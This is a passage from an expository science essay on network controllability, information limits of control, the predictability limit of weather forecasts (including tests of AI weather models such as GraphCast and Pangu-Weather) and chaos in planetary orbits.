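A driver node is a part of a network to which an outside input is applied in order to control the whole. Finding the smallest set of driver nodes by trial and error would be hopeless, since a network of 100 nodes has about 10³⁰ possible sets. Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011), in *Controllability of complex networks*, found a shortcut. Choose as many links as possible, with the restriction that no two of them start at the same node or end at the same node. Every node where no chosen link ends then needs its own input. If M is the largest number of links that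 anyone can choose, the number of driver nodes is

N_D = N − M, or 1 if every node has a chosen link

In a chain of four nodes, all three links qualify, so one driver node at the start is enough. In a hub with three leaves, all the links start at the hub, so only one qualifies and the network needs three driver nodes. Computers can quickly find the largest set of qualifying links, even for networks with hundreds of thousands of nodes.

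Liu and colleagues applied the method to maps of 37 real networks, including these:

| Network | Nodes | Driver nodes (% of nodes) |
|---|---|---|
| Gene regulation in yeast, larger map | 4,441 | 96.5 |
| Gene regulation in yeast, smaller map | 688 | 82.1 |
| WikiVote (trust between users) | 7,115 | 66.6 |
| Epinions (trust between users) | 75,888 | 54.9 |
| Mobile phone contacts | 36,595 | 20.4 |
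| Prison inmates | 67 | 13.4 |
| Slashdot (trust between users) | 82,168 | 4.5 |
| Staff of a manufacturing company | 77 | 1.3 |

The four gene-regulatory maps needed inputs to between 75 and 97 per cent of their nodes. Several social networks needed very few, and Liu and colleagues suggested that a few individuals could in principle control such a network. WikiVote and Epinions are exceptions to this contrast. For the manufacturing company, a single input is enough to control a linear model of its 77 employees, but this does not show that one person could control the company.

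The number needed depends mainly on how many links each node has. Rewiring the networks at random while keeping each node's number of incoming and outgoing links hardly changed the number of driver nodes. In dense random networks, the share of driver nodes is roughly e^(−k/2), where k is the average number of links per node, so with ten links per node it is about 0.7 per cent. Sparse networks with a few large hubs need the most driver nodes. These are usually not the hubs, because a hub with many leaves can independently control only one of them.

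### When one input is enough

In *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*, published about a month later, Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011) objected to an assumption behind these figures. Unless the map of a network includes a link from a node to itself, the method assumes that the node keeps its value forever when nothing acts on it. In reality, proteins break down, neurons return to rest and animals die. If every node decays, every node has a link to itself. Choosing all of these links leaves no node unmatched, so any network needs only one driver node.

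The proof by Cowan and colleagues resembles the example of the two leaves. If all the nodes decay at different rates, one signal sent to all of them can set each one separately, even if no links connect them. Cowan and colleagues also show that the signal only needs to act directly on the smallest set of nodes from which links lead to all the others.

One signal can still enter a network at many points. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) therefore distinguishes driver nodes, which correspond to independent signals, from driven nodes, which receive a signal. If every node has decay, the method can give a single driver node that connects to the entire network.

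Cowan and colleagues call the idea of controlling real networks with one input "neither reasonable nor practical" and use it to argue that structural controllability is the wrong tool. They accept that a controller that acts much faster than the nodes decay could reasonably ignore the decay. But the structural method treats every term as either zero or not zero, so it can't represent decay as slow. The two sides seem to agree on the mathematics. Cowan and colleagues thank Liu and Slotine for help with the arguments, and Liu and Barabási's review includes a hub whose two leaves become controllable when one of them gets a link to itself.

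Controllability also doesn't guarantee that the system will stay where the controller puts it. In the example above, the slower leaf reaches 1 and the faster leaf reaches 0, but they then drift away, because the hub would have to stay at 1 to hold the first and at 0 to hold the second. Cowan and colleagues point out that holding several quantities at chosen levels takes at least as many independent inputs as there are quantities. An ecologist who wants to hold 20 species at chosen population sizes needs at least 20 independent ways to intervene, even if one would be enough to pass Kalman's test.

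### Control energy

If the leaves decay at rates of 1 and 1.01, the rank is still 3, but the leaves separate very slowly. For them to finish at 1 and 0 after the same 0.69 units of time, the first pulse must raise both leaves to about 290, and the second must lower both by about 144. Cowan and colleagues call such systems almost uncontrollable, and they think engineers should worry more about these systems than about the yes-or-no test.

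The usual measure of the effort is the control energy, which is the integral of the squared inputs over time. For a linear system, the least energy that reaches a target is

E = zᵀW⁻¹z

where z is the difference between the target and the state the system would reach by itself. The matrix W, the controllability Gramian, measures how strongly the inputs can move the state in each direction in the time available. Kalman's condition is equivalent to W having an inverse. If the inputs barely affect some direction, W still has an inverse, but it contains enormous numbers.

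Sun and Motter (2013), in *Controllability transition and nonlocality in network control*, show how much the two criteria can differ. Their example is a chain of nodes without decay, with an input only at the first node. For a chain of any length, Kalman's matrix is the identity matrix, which is the best possible result. From their formula, one can calculate the least energy needed to move the last node by one unit in one unit of time and have every other node back at zero at the end.

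| Nodes in the chain | Least control energy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 12 |
| 3 | 720 |
| 4 | 100,800 |
| 5 | 25 million |
| 10 | 6 × 10²¹ |

Giving the controller ten units of time instead of one greatly reduces the energy needed to control the chain of ten nodes, to about 590. In a system where disturbances grow fast, however, the controller may not have that much time.

Sun and Motter also simulated random networks in which every node had a link to itself, so that one driver node was enough in theory. They calculated the least-energy inputs and checked whether these brought the network to within a millionth of a unit of its target. With few driver nodes, the inputs always failed to do so. The success rate jumped from nearly zero to nearly one when about 20 per cent of the nodes were driver nodes, and the jump was sharper in larger networks.

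The failures come from rounding errors, which W⁻¹ magnifies. Greater precision helps little, because the magnification grows exponentially as the number of driver nodes falls. Sun and Motter compare this to chaos, in which each extra digit extends a forecast by only a fixed amount.

The routes are also surprisingly long. In a system with dx₁/dt = x₁ + u and dx₂/dt = x₁, the second variable rises whenever the first is positive. To lower x₂ slightly, a controller must first push x₁ below zero and then bring it back, much as a driver has to move a car back and forth to shift it sideways. In random networks of 100 nodes with 15 driver nodes, the average route to a target 0.01 away was about 100,000 units long. A linear model of a real system is usually accurate only near one state, so a long detour takes the system to states where the model is wrong.

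These simulations tested plans worked out in advance and aimed at targets in random directions. Feedback could correct some of the errors, and few people need to bring every part of a network to an arbitrary value. Researchers have adjusted their goals accordingly. *Prevalence and scalable control of localized networks* (Duan, Nishikawa and Motter, 2022) describes a shift from testing whether a network can be controlled to measuring how hard it is to control, and from controlling entire networks to controlling chosen parts.

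### Switching between stable states

Biologists had already changed cells from one type to another with far fewer inputs than the 2011 figures suggested. Müller and Schuppert (2011), in *Few inputs can reprogram biological networks*, cite conversions such as connective-tissue cells into neurons or heart muscle. These took one to five transcription factors, proteins that switch genes on and off, in cells with about 30,000 genes. They think this is possible because genes act in large coordinated groups. Some studies suggest that five to fifteen patterns of gene activity are enough to distinguish most cell types and conditions.

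Liu, Slotine and Barabási replied that reprogramming a cell is not full control. A cell type is an attractor, a state or cycle to which a system returns by itself from nearby states. The starting states that lead to an attractor form its basin. To change a cell's type, biologists only have to push the cell into another basin, and its own dynamics then carry it to the new attractor. Full control would mean setting the activity of every gene to any chosen level, including combinations that no living cell has. Similarly, one input at a hub is enough if the goal is only to raise all the leaves together, regardless of the differences between them.

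Lorenz's fluid with r at 10 shows why switching is so much easier. The fluid can settle into rolls in either direction. To reverse the rolls, a controller only has to push the fluid across the boundary between the two basins of attraction. The push needs little precision, and the fluid then settles into the new state and stays there without further control.

Liu and colleagues also accepted that their figure of 80 per cent for gene networks was partly due to incomplete maps. They suspected that researchers had found less than a tenth of the regulatory links. They estimated that ten times as many links would reduce the share of driver nodes to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, and that genes which regulate themselves would lower it further. The 11 per cent is a rough guess, since it relies on a formula for dense random networks, but it shows that the original figure is unreliable.

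Gates and Rocha (2015), in *Control of complex networks requires both structure and dynamics*, tested whether wiring maps can identify the inputs needed to control a network. They used Boolean networks, in which each variable is on or off and changes by a fixed rule, that were small enough to check every possible state. One pattern of links between three variables allowed 64 sets of rules. According to the wiring, a single variable should control all 64 networks, but it fully controlled only eight. Even among the 20 networks in which every link had an effect, it controlled only four.

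They then studied a model of 17 genes and proteins that shape the body segments of a fruit fly. Controlling three variables was enough to switch the model from any attractor to any other. Lin's method selected sets of four and predicted that these would give full control. But controlling the best of these sets could take the model to only about 7 per cent of its possible states from an average starting point, while a different set of four could take it to 12 per cent. So the number of inputs estimated from the wiring was too high for switching and too low for full control. In a 12-variable model of cell division in yeast, the estimate was too low for both. Controlling the one variable that Lin's method selected could take the model to only 19 per cent of the other attractors on average, whereas controlling a set of four could take it to all of them.

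None of this contradicts Lin's theorem, because the theorem is about linear systems and Boolean networks aren't linear. But it does undermine applying the theorem to cells without knowing how their parts respond. Liu and Barabási nearly concede this in their review, which lists an accurate map, the equations of motion and their parameters as typical requirements for control. They still maintain that researchers can address many basic problems without knowing all the details. Researchers have since applied controllability theory to worms, human brains and language models.

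The yeast model also shows that stability can help or hinder a controller. Its normal cycle of cell division has a large basin of attraction, so a controller can steer the cell into the cycle using many different variables, but out of it using only a few.

### Requisite variety

A controller with an input to every node and unlimited energy must still match its response to the disturbance. In the 1950s the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby expressed this as the law of requisite variety. Suppose that a system can face D different disturbances, that a controller has R possible responses, and that under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Each response can then bring at most one disturbance to a given outcome, so at most R disturbances can end in that outcome, and there are at least D/R different outcomes.

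If a controller has three responses and faces 12 possible disturbances, at least four outcomes are possible. To guarantee a single outcome, it needs 12 responses and has to identify which disturbance has occurred.

The law allows a controller to be simpler than the system it controls, though people sometimes read it as ruling this out. This is possible because many systems remove disturbances by themselves. A ball in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after any small push, so different disturbances lead to the same outcome without any controller. The controller also has less to do when its user doesn't care about the difference between two outcomes and counts them as one.

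Ashby's law counts possibilities and ignores how likely they are. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, derived a bound that takes probabilities into account. They measure uncertainty about a system's state as entropy, in bits, and compare control with and without measurement:

ΔH_feedback ≤ ΔH_blind + I

Here ΔH_feedback is the entropy reduction a controller achieves with measurements, ΔH_blind is the largest reduction possible without them, and I is the information the measurements give about the state. Each bit of information therefore lets the controller remove at most one extra bit of entropy.

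A switch that is equally likely to be on or off has one bit of uncertainty. A controller that can only flip the switch or leave it alone can't reduce that uncertainty without a sensor, but with a perfect sensor it can always turn the switch off. A sensor that is right 90 per cent of the time provides about 0.53 bits of information, so at least 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain. If the controller can instead reset the switch to off from either position, it removes the entire bit without a sensor.

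This bound covers a single round of measurement and action. In a longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd leave for future work both systems with many interacting parts and controllers that remember and learn.

### The data-rate theorem

An unstable system creates new uncertainty all the time, so its controller needs a steady supply of information. The data-rate theorem gives the minimum. Consider an error x that grows by a factor of λ at every step, to which the controller adds a correction u:

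x_{k+1} = λx_k + u_k

In Heninger's pinball machine, λ is at least 5 per bounce. Suppose it is exactly 5 and the controller knows that the error lies somewhere in a range of width w. After one bounce, the range is 5w wide. A nudge moves the range but doesn't make it narrower, so only a measurement can do that. A measurement of R bits can distinguish 2^R equal parts of the range, which leaves a width of 5w/2^R. To stop the range from growing, the controller needs

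R ≥ log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits per bounce

With two bits per bounce, the range grows by a quarter at every bounce and is nine times as wide after ten. It shrinks by more than a third at every bounce with three bits. The minimum applies to the average number of bits per bounce, so seven bits every three bounces are just enough, because 2⁷ is 128, slightly more than 5³, which is 125.

In a system with many variables, each unstable eigenvalue adds to the data rate needed to stabilize it, as Sahai and Mitter show in the second part of *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*. For a linear system, the total is the sum of log₂|λᵢ| over the unstable eigenvalues. According to *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019), the same sum applies to holding a nonlinear system at an equilibrium, with the eigenvalues calculated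 near that point. Keeping a nonlinear system within a wider region is a different problem.

For growth rates λᵢ per unit of time, the minimum is the sum of the positive rates divided by ln 2. Pesin's formula for the entropy rate contains the same kind of sum, so keeping an unstable system in place takes information at the rate at which an observer would need it just to follow small departures. The link to the prediction horizon becomes clear if we rearrange the horizon formula for a single growth rate:

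(λ/ln 2) × T = log₂(Δ/δ₀)

The right-hand side is the number of bits in the initial measurement, relative to the error that the user can tolerate. The forecast loses λ/ln 2 of these bits per unit of time. If the pinball launcher is accurate to a tenth of a millimetre and the tolerable error is 2 centimetres, the forecast starts with log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. At 2.3 bits per bounce, these last for three bounces.

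Forecasting 100 bounces and controlling the ball for 100 bounces both take about 232 bits. The forecaster must get all of them from one measurement, accurate to about one part in 10⁷⁰, while the controller must collect only 2.3 bits at each bounce. Faster error growth therefore makes both tasks harder, but long forecasts become impossible at a much lower growth rate than control does.

The data rate needed to control a network can rise much faster than the number of parts. May's unstable web of 400 species has about 22 eigenvalues with positive real parts if the eigenvalues fill their disc evenly, as the circular law predicts. Keeping the web near its balance then takes at least 3.4 bits per unit of time. In a web of 800 species with the same σ and C, about 131 eigenvalues have positive real parts and the largest are bigger, so the minimum is about 61 bits per unit of time. Even that rate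 is tiny by modern standards. But the theorem assumes that the controller knows the equations exactly, can act on every unstable combination of species, and can extract the relevant bits from its measurements.

The information needed to control a system can depend more on the target state than on the system's size. With the heating parameter r at 28, Lorenz's fluid produces about 1.3 bits of information per unit of time when it moves freely. Holding it at rest takes at least 17 bits per unit of time, because small disturbances to the state of rest grow very quickly at that level of heating. Holding it in a steady roll takes only about 0.27 bits per unit of time, because disturbances to the roll grow slowly.

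### Unreliable sensors and the price of precision

Better algorithms can't overcome limits of this kind. *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2020) explains that information-theoretic bounds hold for any stabilising controller that uses only past and present data, including controllers based on machine learning. Older results, such as Hendrik Bode's theorem on how well feedback can suppress disturbances, held only for narrower classes of controller.

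Unreliable measurements make control harder. In the first part of their paper, Sahai and Mitter show that a noisy channel must also have a capacity of at least log₂ λ, and that even this may not prevent occasional large errors. Suppose every bounce adds a small disturbance and a sensor fails at one bounce in ten. The chance of n failures in a row is 10⁻ⁿ, and the error grows 5ⁿ-fold during them. The average error stays finite, because 5 × 0.1 is below 1, but the average squared error is infinite, because 25 × 0.1 is above 1. A controller can therefore do well most of the time, while the error in the ball's position is occasionally enormous.

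The data-rate theorem gives the minimum information rate needed to stabilize a system, but not how much more is needed for greater precision. It sets no minimum for a stable system that noise keeps disturbing. Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control*, derive a bound for both cases. The controller needs information at least as fast as the system's entropy would begin to rise if control stopped while the system was in the condition the controller maintains.

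One of Leighton and colleagues' examples is a memory bit that flips at random, on average once per unit of time. To keep the bit at 0 for a fraction ρ of the time, the controller needs at least (2ρ − 1) log₂(ρ/(1 − ρ)) bits of information per unit of time. Keeping it at 0 for 70 per cent of the time takes about 0.5 bits, 99 per cent takes 6.5, and 99.9 per cent takes 9.9. Perfect control would take an unlimited amount. They also found that the controller that needs the least information occasionally flips a correct bit to the wrong value, because avoiding every such mistake would take more information.

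Leighton and colleagues cite estimates that a bacterium swimming towards food uses about a hundredth of a bit of information per second. Some species swim straight and sometimes reverse direction, depending on whether conditions are improving. In a simplified model in which the cell can sense only how directly it is heading towards the food, this strategy performs nearly as well as the best possible controller with the same amount of information.

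## Computer simulations of weather and planetary orbits

Lorenz's 1969 argument implies that better data can't extend a weather forecast past some fixed time limit, but the length of that limit depends on features his model left out, such as thunderstorms. Meteorologists estimate it with twin experiments, in which they start two simulations from almost identical states and measure how fast the two diverge. One simulation stands for the real weather and the other for the forecast. Both use the same equations, so any difference between them comes from the starting states. A twin experiment therefore measures how far ahead a forecaster with a perfect model could predict the simulated weather. The result applies to the real atmosphere only if errors in the simulation spread from small scales to large ones at a realistic speed.

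### From storm clouds to planetary waves

In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) made five versions of an estimate of the state of the atmosphere on 26 June 2021, when there were strong storms over North America. The versions differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty in such estimates. Selz and Craig ran a simulation from each version in ICON, a physics-based model from Germany, on a grid with 2.5 km spacing, fine enough to simulate thunderstorms directly.

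They measured the divergence at roughly the height of the jet stream, using the difference kinetic energy:

DKE = var(u) + var(v)

Here u and v are the two horizontal components of the wind, and the variance is taken across the five runs. In the first 12 hours the DKE rose by a factor of about 100,000. Energy depends on the square of speed, so the wind differences grew about 300-fold. If a forecast's starting wind errors were a thousand times smaller than today's, they would therefore grow within half a day to about a third of today's starting errors.

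In 2007 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues divided this growth into three stages. The first occurs inside storms. When moist air rises, its water vapour condenses and releases heat, which makes the air rise faster, so a tiny difference in temperature or humidity can determine where a storm forms. Within 6 to 12 hours, the clouds in one simulation are unrelated to those in the other. In the second stage, air flowing out of the storm tops and waves travelling through the surrounding air spread the differences over a wider area. This takes about another day, while the winds adjust to the Earth's rotation. In the third stage, the differences grow within the large weather systems along the jet stream. They now double only about once a day, but they keep spreading to larger scales until even the planetary waves, which are thousands of kilometres long, no longer match.

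Individual storms do not always follow this sequence. Groot and Riemer (2025), in *When tiny convective spread affects a midlatitude jet*, examined three storm systems over Europe in June 2019, using 51 simulations that also began with a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. All three systems went through the first stage. In one, differences in the outflow then shifted the jet stream, and the disturbance grew as it moved downstream. In another, which lay near an unusually straight stretch of the jet, the disturbance mostly stayed in the local winds. The third showed almost no trace of the later stages. The model represented storms with a simplified scheme that tends to underestimate error growth, so it may have missed some effects. Still, these differences suggest that the horizon varies with the weather.

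### The length of the weather horizon

In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), Zhang, Sun and colleagues ran experiments on two of the most detailed global models of the time. They ran ensembles of the 9 km forecasting model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), and twin experiments with a 3 km American model. According to Penn State, where Zhang worked, they put the limit for predicting day-to-day weather in the middle latitudes at about two weeks on average. At the time, forecasts were reliable up to nine or ten days ahead.

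They also estimated that if starting errors fell to a tenth of their current size and the model were nearly perfect, forecasts would last at most five days longer. A tenfold reduction is 3.3 halvings, so a gain of five days corresponds to errors that double every day and a half. In a simple chaotic system, another tenfold reduction would add five more days.

Selz and Craig's long simulations show why that doesn't happen in the weather. They varied the starting differences from 100 per cent of today's uncertainty down to 0.1 per cent, ran the simulations for 45 days, and recorded how long the DKE took to reach a quarter of its final level. Down to about 10 per cent, each halving of the starting differences added about the same number of days. Below that, smaller starting errors grew faster, so each further halving added less, and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days. An earlier study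 by Selz and others had found the same threshold, at which the spread of errors from small scales becomes more important than the direct growth of errors in large weather systems.

Operational forecasts still start with errors well above this threshold. These errors enter the third stage of growth immediately, so the butterfly effect does not yet limit the forecasts.

Other simulations give somewhat longer horizons. Judt (2018), in *Insights into Atmospheric Predictability through Global Convection-Permitting Model Simulations*, ran pairs of nearly identical simulations of the whole atmosphere on a 4 km grid. Judt estimated that the limit of prediction averages two to three weeks globally and concluded that it is finite however small the initial error. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, summarise this and related work as giving limits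 of 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

Some of the spread between 12 days and three weeks comes from the choice of threshold. When DKE reaches a quarter of its final value, wind differences are half their final size, and a forecast is poor but not yet worthless. Setting the threshold where the two simulations are completely unrelated gives a longer horizon. The meteorologists Nedjeljka Žagar and Istvan Szunyogh questioned the methods and experiments of Zhang and colleagues, and Zhang's co-authors answered in *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020).

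In the tropics, the intrinsic and practical limits are far apart. Judt's later study, *Atmospheric predictability of the tropics, middle latitudes, and polar regions* (2020), concludes that forecasts have not reached the limits of predictability, "especially in the tropics", and recommends models that simulate storms directly. Yet *Mid-Latitude Versus Tropical Scales of Predictability and Their Implications* (2025) describes a lack of short-term predictability in the tropics, even in forecasts based on machine learning, and advises forecasters to rely more on long-term statistics. Both can be right if tropical errors grow quickly at first but take a long time to spoil forecasts of the larger pattern.

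### How far ahead forecasts are useful today

The usual test of a forecast's skill uses the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about half its value at sea level. A map of this height shows highs, lows and the bends of the jet stream. Forecasters subtract the normal value for the season from both the forecast map and the observed one, then calculate the correlation between the two sets of differences, called the anomaly correlation. A perfect forecast scores 1 and a random one about 0. By convention, a forecast is useful if it scores above 0.6.

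Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that, by this test, Pangu-Weather, an AI model published in 2023, makes useful forecasts up to 9.3 days ahead. A coarser model that they trained reached 9.1 days. Both scores are several days short of the two-week limit. They are close to the nine or ten days that Penn State gave for physics-based forecasts in 2019, although Penn State did not specify the same test. Hassanzadeh and colleagues report that AI models now outperform the best physics-based models on many common measures and need far less computing, but they also cite work in which physics-based models were better at forecasting record-breaking extremes. Leading weather centres, including ECMWF with its AIFS model, have begun to use AI models.

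Forecasters can predict further ahead if they give up some detail. The average of many simulations leaves out features that differ between them, and Vonich and Hakim cite a 2015 study in which such forecasts kept some skill for about 23 days. These forecasts are partly statistical, so they don't conflict with a two-week limit on predicting the particular course of the weather.

### A search for better starting states

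Most AI weather models are neural networks that contain no equations of motion. They take the state of the atmosphere as input and return an estimate of its state several hours later. Developers train them on about 40 years of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physics-based model. To make a longer forecast, the user feeds each output back in as the next input.

Vonich and Hakim used one of these networks, GraphCast, to argue that the two-week limit may be wrong. They ran forecasts from 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. They compared each forecast with the weather that followed, calculated how every number in the starting state had contributed to the error, and adjusted all the numbers slightly to reduce it. They repeated this hundreds of times, at first comparing two days of weather and eventually 14.

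The average squared error at ten days fell by 86 per cent, so the typical error fell by about 63 per cent. Squared error fell by at least 77 per cent in all 732 forecasts. For 61 of the starting times, Vonich and Hakim then used more precise arithmetic and extended the adjustment to use 32 days of subsequent weather. The correlation between these forecasts and the real weather stayed statistically significant for 33 days and above the 0.6 threshold for 27.5 days. The adjustments were about as large as the normal uncertainty in the reanalysis, so the data didn't rule out the new starting states.

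This shows that there are starting states from which GraphCast stays close to the real weather for about a month. But the result is a hindcast, because finding these states requires knowing the weather of the following weeks, which a forecaster doesn't. The forecaster also couldn't reuse last month's adjustments, because the similarity between one adjustment and the next faded within 1 to 1.5 days for temperature, wind and pressure patterns. Adding the average of all the adjustments to the usual starting state reduced the error by only 1 to 2 per cent. Vonich and Hakim do not claim to have a method that works in real time.

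They do claim that the result reveals something about the atmosphere. If errors from storms always ruined the large-scale forecast within two weeks, they argue, no starting state should produce a good forecast for a month. They compared their forecasts with the real weather, which is an advantage over twin experiments, which compare two runs of the same model. They conclude that small-scale errors may affect the large scales only weakly.

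Another explanation is shadowing, in which a simulation with rounding errors stays close to an exact path from a nearby starting state. Storms may act on the large-scale weather somewhat as rounding errors act on a simulation. If so, GraphCast could follow the disturbed weather from a suitably altered start even though nobody could have predicted the disturbances. There were many ways to adjust the start, because a starting state in GraphCast contains roughly ten million numbers and chaos amplifies small changes to them. Researchers who simulate weather control rely on the same amplification. The comparison isn't exact, since storms disturb the weather far more than rounding errors disturb a simulation, but it means that finding a good starting state afterwards doesn't show that the weather was predictable beforehand.

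### What a second model reveals

An adjusted starting state might improve the forecast because it is closer to the true state of the atmosphere, or because it cancels mistakes that GraphCast would otherwise make. To distinguish these explanations, Vonich and Hakim ran Pangu-Weather from the states they had adjusted for GraphCast. If the adjustments only corrected the reanalysis, both models should benefit about equally. If they only cancelled GraphCast's mistakes, Pangu-Weather should not benefit at all.

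The adjustments helped Pangu-Weather most at day four, when they lowered its average squared error by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast. They made some of Pangu-Weather's forecasts worse. Some of the benefit therefore seems to carry over between models, but much of it seems specific to GraphCast. Vonich and Hakim's earlier case study of the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave had found similar gains in both models at ten days, so the larger sample weakened their case.

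The 21 per cent may understate the real correction, because Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted data. It takes one state as input, without vertical wind or rainfall, whereas GraphCast takes two states six hours apart. The average adjustment also makes physical sense. It strengthens the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and independent balloon measurements indicate that the reanalysis makes part of this circulation too weak. But both models were trained on the same reanalysis, so they may share some errors, and an adjustment that cancels a shared error would improve both models' forecasts. Running a physics-based model from the adjusted states, which Vonich and Hakim suggest as future work, would be a stronger test.

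### AI models without a butterfly effect

Selz and Craig tested ICON and six AI models (Pangu-Weather, Aurora, FourCastNet, GraphCast, NeuralGCM and GenCast) for the butterfly effect. They looked for rapid early growth of errors, growth in areas of rain and at small scales, a leading role for the air flowing out of storms, and a forecast horizon that stops lengthening as the initial error shrinks. ICON met all of these criteria at least roughly, even on coarse grids, but none of the AI models reproduced them in a physically consistent way.

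| Model | Rapid early error growth | Apparent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| ICON (physics-based) | Yes, in storms | 12 to 13 days |
| GraphCast on a graphics processor | Yes, from numerical noise | About 15 days |
| GraphCast on an ordinary processor | Yes, from weaker noise | About 17 days |
| NeuralGCM on a graphics processor | Yes, from numerical noise | About 17 days |
| FourCastNet and GenCast on a graphics processor | Slight, from numerical noise | Unclear |
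| NeuralGCM and FourCastNet on an ordinary processor | No | No limit |
| Pangu-Weather and Aurora | No | No limit |

The models without rapid error growth behaved like Lorenz's three equations. They were chaotic, but each reduction in the initial error kept extending the forecast. Taken literally, they imply that the weather is predictable arbitrarily far ahead. The other models seemed to have a limit, but it came from rounding errors. AI models usually calculate with fewer digits on graphics processors, and the resulting errors were larger than the tiny differences Selz and Craig had introduced. Rounded numbers from a printout had altered Lorenz's simulation in much the same way. The noise from rounding had no connection with rain, and in two models it vanished on an ordinary processor.

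Selz and Craig studied error growth from a single starting date, although their measurements covered the whole globe. They found no sign that the missing butterfly effect harms everyday forecasts. Today's starting errors are so large that the growth of errors in large weather systems matters most, and the AI models reproduce this growth well. But the missing effect does make the models unreliable for measuring the intrinsic limit. Vonich and Hakim take the opposite view, suggesting that the lack of rapid early growth in such models may correctly describe the large scales. In their own twin experiment with GraphCast, errors doubled about once a day after a brief decline.

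### Why leaving out the small scales helps

Selz and Craig trace the problem to the training data, a reanalysis whose errors are a thousand times larger than the differences in their tests. A network trained on it has no examples of how such small differences grow, and it learns to give nearly the same forecast for nearly the same input.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues also blame the training data, but their explanation is coarse-graining. The data describe the atmosphere at widely spaced points and at intervals of hours, so they leave out the small, fast motions through which errors first grow. A network can still learn the average effect of storms on the large-scale weather. Because it doesn't have to simulate individual storms, it can't misplace one and carry the error into the rest of the forecast.

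To test this, they used Lorenz 96, a simple system of equations with 8 slow variables that stand for large-scale weather and 256 fast ones that stand for small-scale processes. They trained 12 networks of identical design on different versions of the data, which varied in whether they included the fast variables and in the interval between successive states. The network trained on the coarsest data had no butterfly effect. The one trained on complete data reproduced something close to it, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times less accurate. In the coarsest version, the Lyapunov exponent of the slow variables was about an eighth of its true value.

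This experiment favours coarse-graining over Selz and Craig's explanation. The training data came from the equations and contained no observational error, yet the butterfly effect disappeared when the fast variables were missing. The same happened with data from a simplified climate model. Selz and Craig's explanation could still describe an additional problem with real weather data, which contain observational errors and also lack the fast variables.

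Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to run backwards, from today's weather to yesterday's. Physical equations fail very quickly at this because friction and mixing smooth out small differences over time. Running the equations backwards magnifies those differences, and the smallest grow fastest. But a network trained on reanalysis produced useful "backcasts" for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for the matching forecasts. Backcasting worked for that long because the coarse data contain little of the small-scale detail whose growth would ruin the calculation. The backcasts' shorter range shows that some irreversibility remains. In Lorenz 96, backcasts broke down once the networks had the complete data.

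They tested the four official versions of Pangu-Weather, a full weather model, which advance the forecast by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. Small errors grew faster with shorter steps, and forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days with daily steps but only 2.0 days with hourly steps.

This drop is weaker evidence than the Lorenz 96 results. An hourly model takes 24 steps to cover a day instead of one, so the errors from each step have more chances to build up. Selz and Craig note that the versions with short steps are less accurate, and that the designers intended them only to fill the gaps between longer steps. The hourly version also produces small-scale variations that barely exist in the reanalysis, and its errors don't grow fastest where it rains. Hassanzadeh and colleagues accept that this isn't the real butterfly effect. The Lorenz 96 comparison is cleaner because they could add or remove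 the fast variables while keeping the time step the same.

Coarse-graining can therefore explain why AI forecasts are so accurate without implying that the atmosphere has a longer predictability horizon. The slow growth of errors is a property of the simplified system that the network has learned. Individual storms still affect the real weather, and a model that represents only their average effect can't predict what a particular storm will do to the jet stream. Machine learning has brought the practical limit closer to the intrinsic one, but no forecast made in these experiments without knowledge of the outcome stayed useful beyond two weeks.

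### Chaos among the planets

Astronomers also use coarse-graining. In *Long-term dynamics of the solar system inner planets*, Mogavero and Laskar (2021) replaced each planet with a ring of matter spread along its orbit and calculated how the rings slowly turn, tilt and stretch under each other's gravity. This discards the planets' positions along their orbits, as well as oscillations with periods of less than about 5,000 years. The model still reproduced the Lyapunov exponent of the inner solar system, because the discarded motions contribute very little to its chaos.

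The chaos comes from resonances. Each planet's orbit is an ellipse that slowly rotates, and the direction of its tilt also changes. If two of these slow motions keep pace, small pulls that would normally cancel out add up instead. A single resonance produces regular motion, but where two overlap, the orbit can switch irregularly between them. In *Chaos in the Solar System*, Lecar, Franklin and colleagues (2000) attribute every known case of chaos in the solar system to overlapping resonances. In *Theory of Secular Chaos and Mercury's Orbit*, Lithwick and Wu (2010) identified the ones that affect Mercury, which mainly involve Jupiter and Venus. They calculated that Mercury's orbit becomes chaotic when those two planets' orbits depart by a few per cent from circles in a common plane, and the real orbits are close to that threshold.

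Jacques Laskar found in 1989 that the Lyapunov time of the inner solar system is about five million years. Suppose we know the Earth's position to within 15 metres, and a forecast fails when the error reaches 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The ratio of these distances is 10¹⁰, whose natural logarithm is about 23, so the horizon formula gives 23 × 5, or roughly 115 million years. Knowing the position to within the width of an atom would extend the horizon to about 240 million years. That is less than 5 per cent of the roughly five billion years the Sun has left, so nobody can predict where the Earth will be in its orbit near the end of the Sun's life.

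### The odds of a collision

Although positions are unpredictable that far ahead, astronomers can estimate the chance that a planet will leave its present orbit. In 2009 Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau simulated the solar system 2,501 times over five billion years, from starting states that all agreed with the measurements. In about 1 per cent of the simulations, Mercury's orbit became elongated enough for it to hit Venus or the Sun. Lithwick and Wu therefore estimate the chance of such a collision at roughly 1 per cent.

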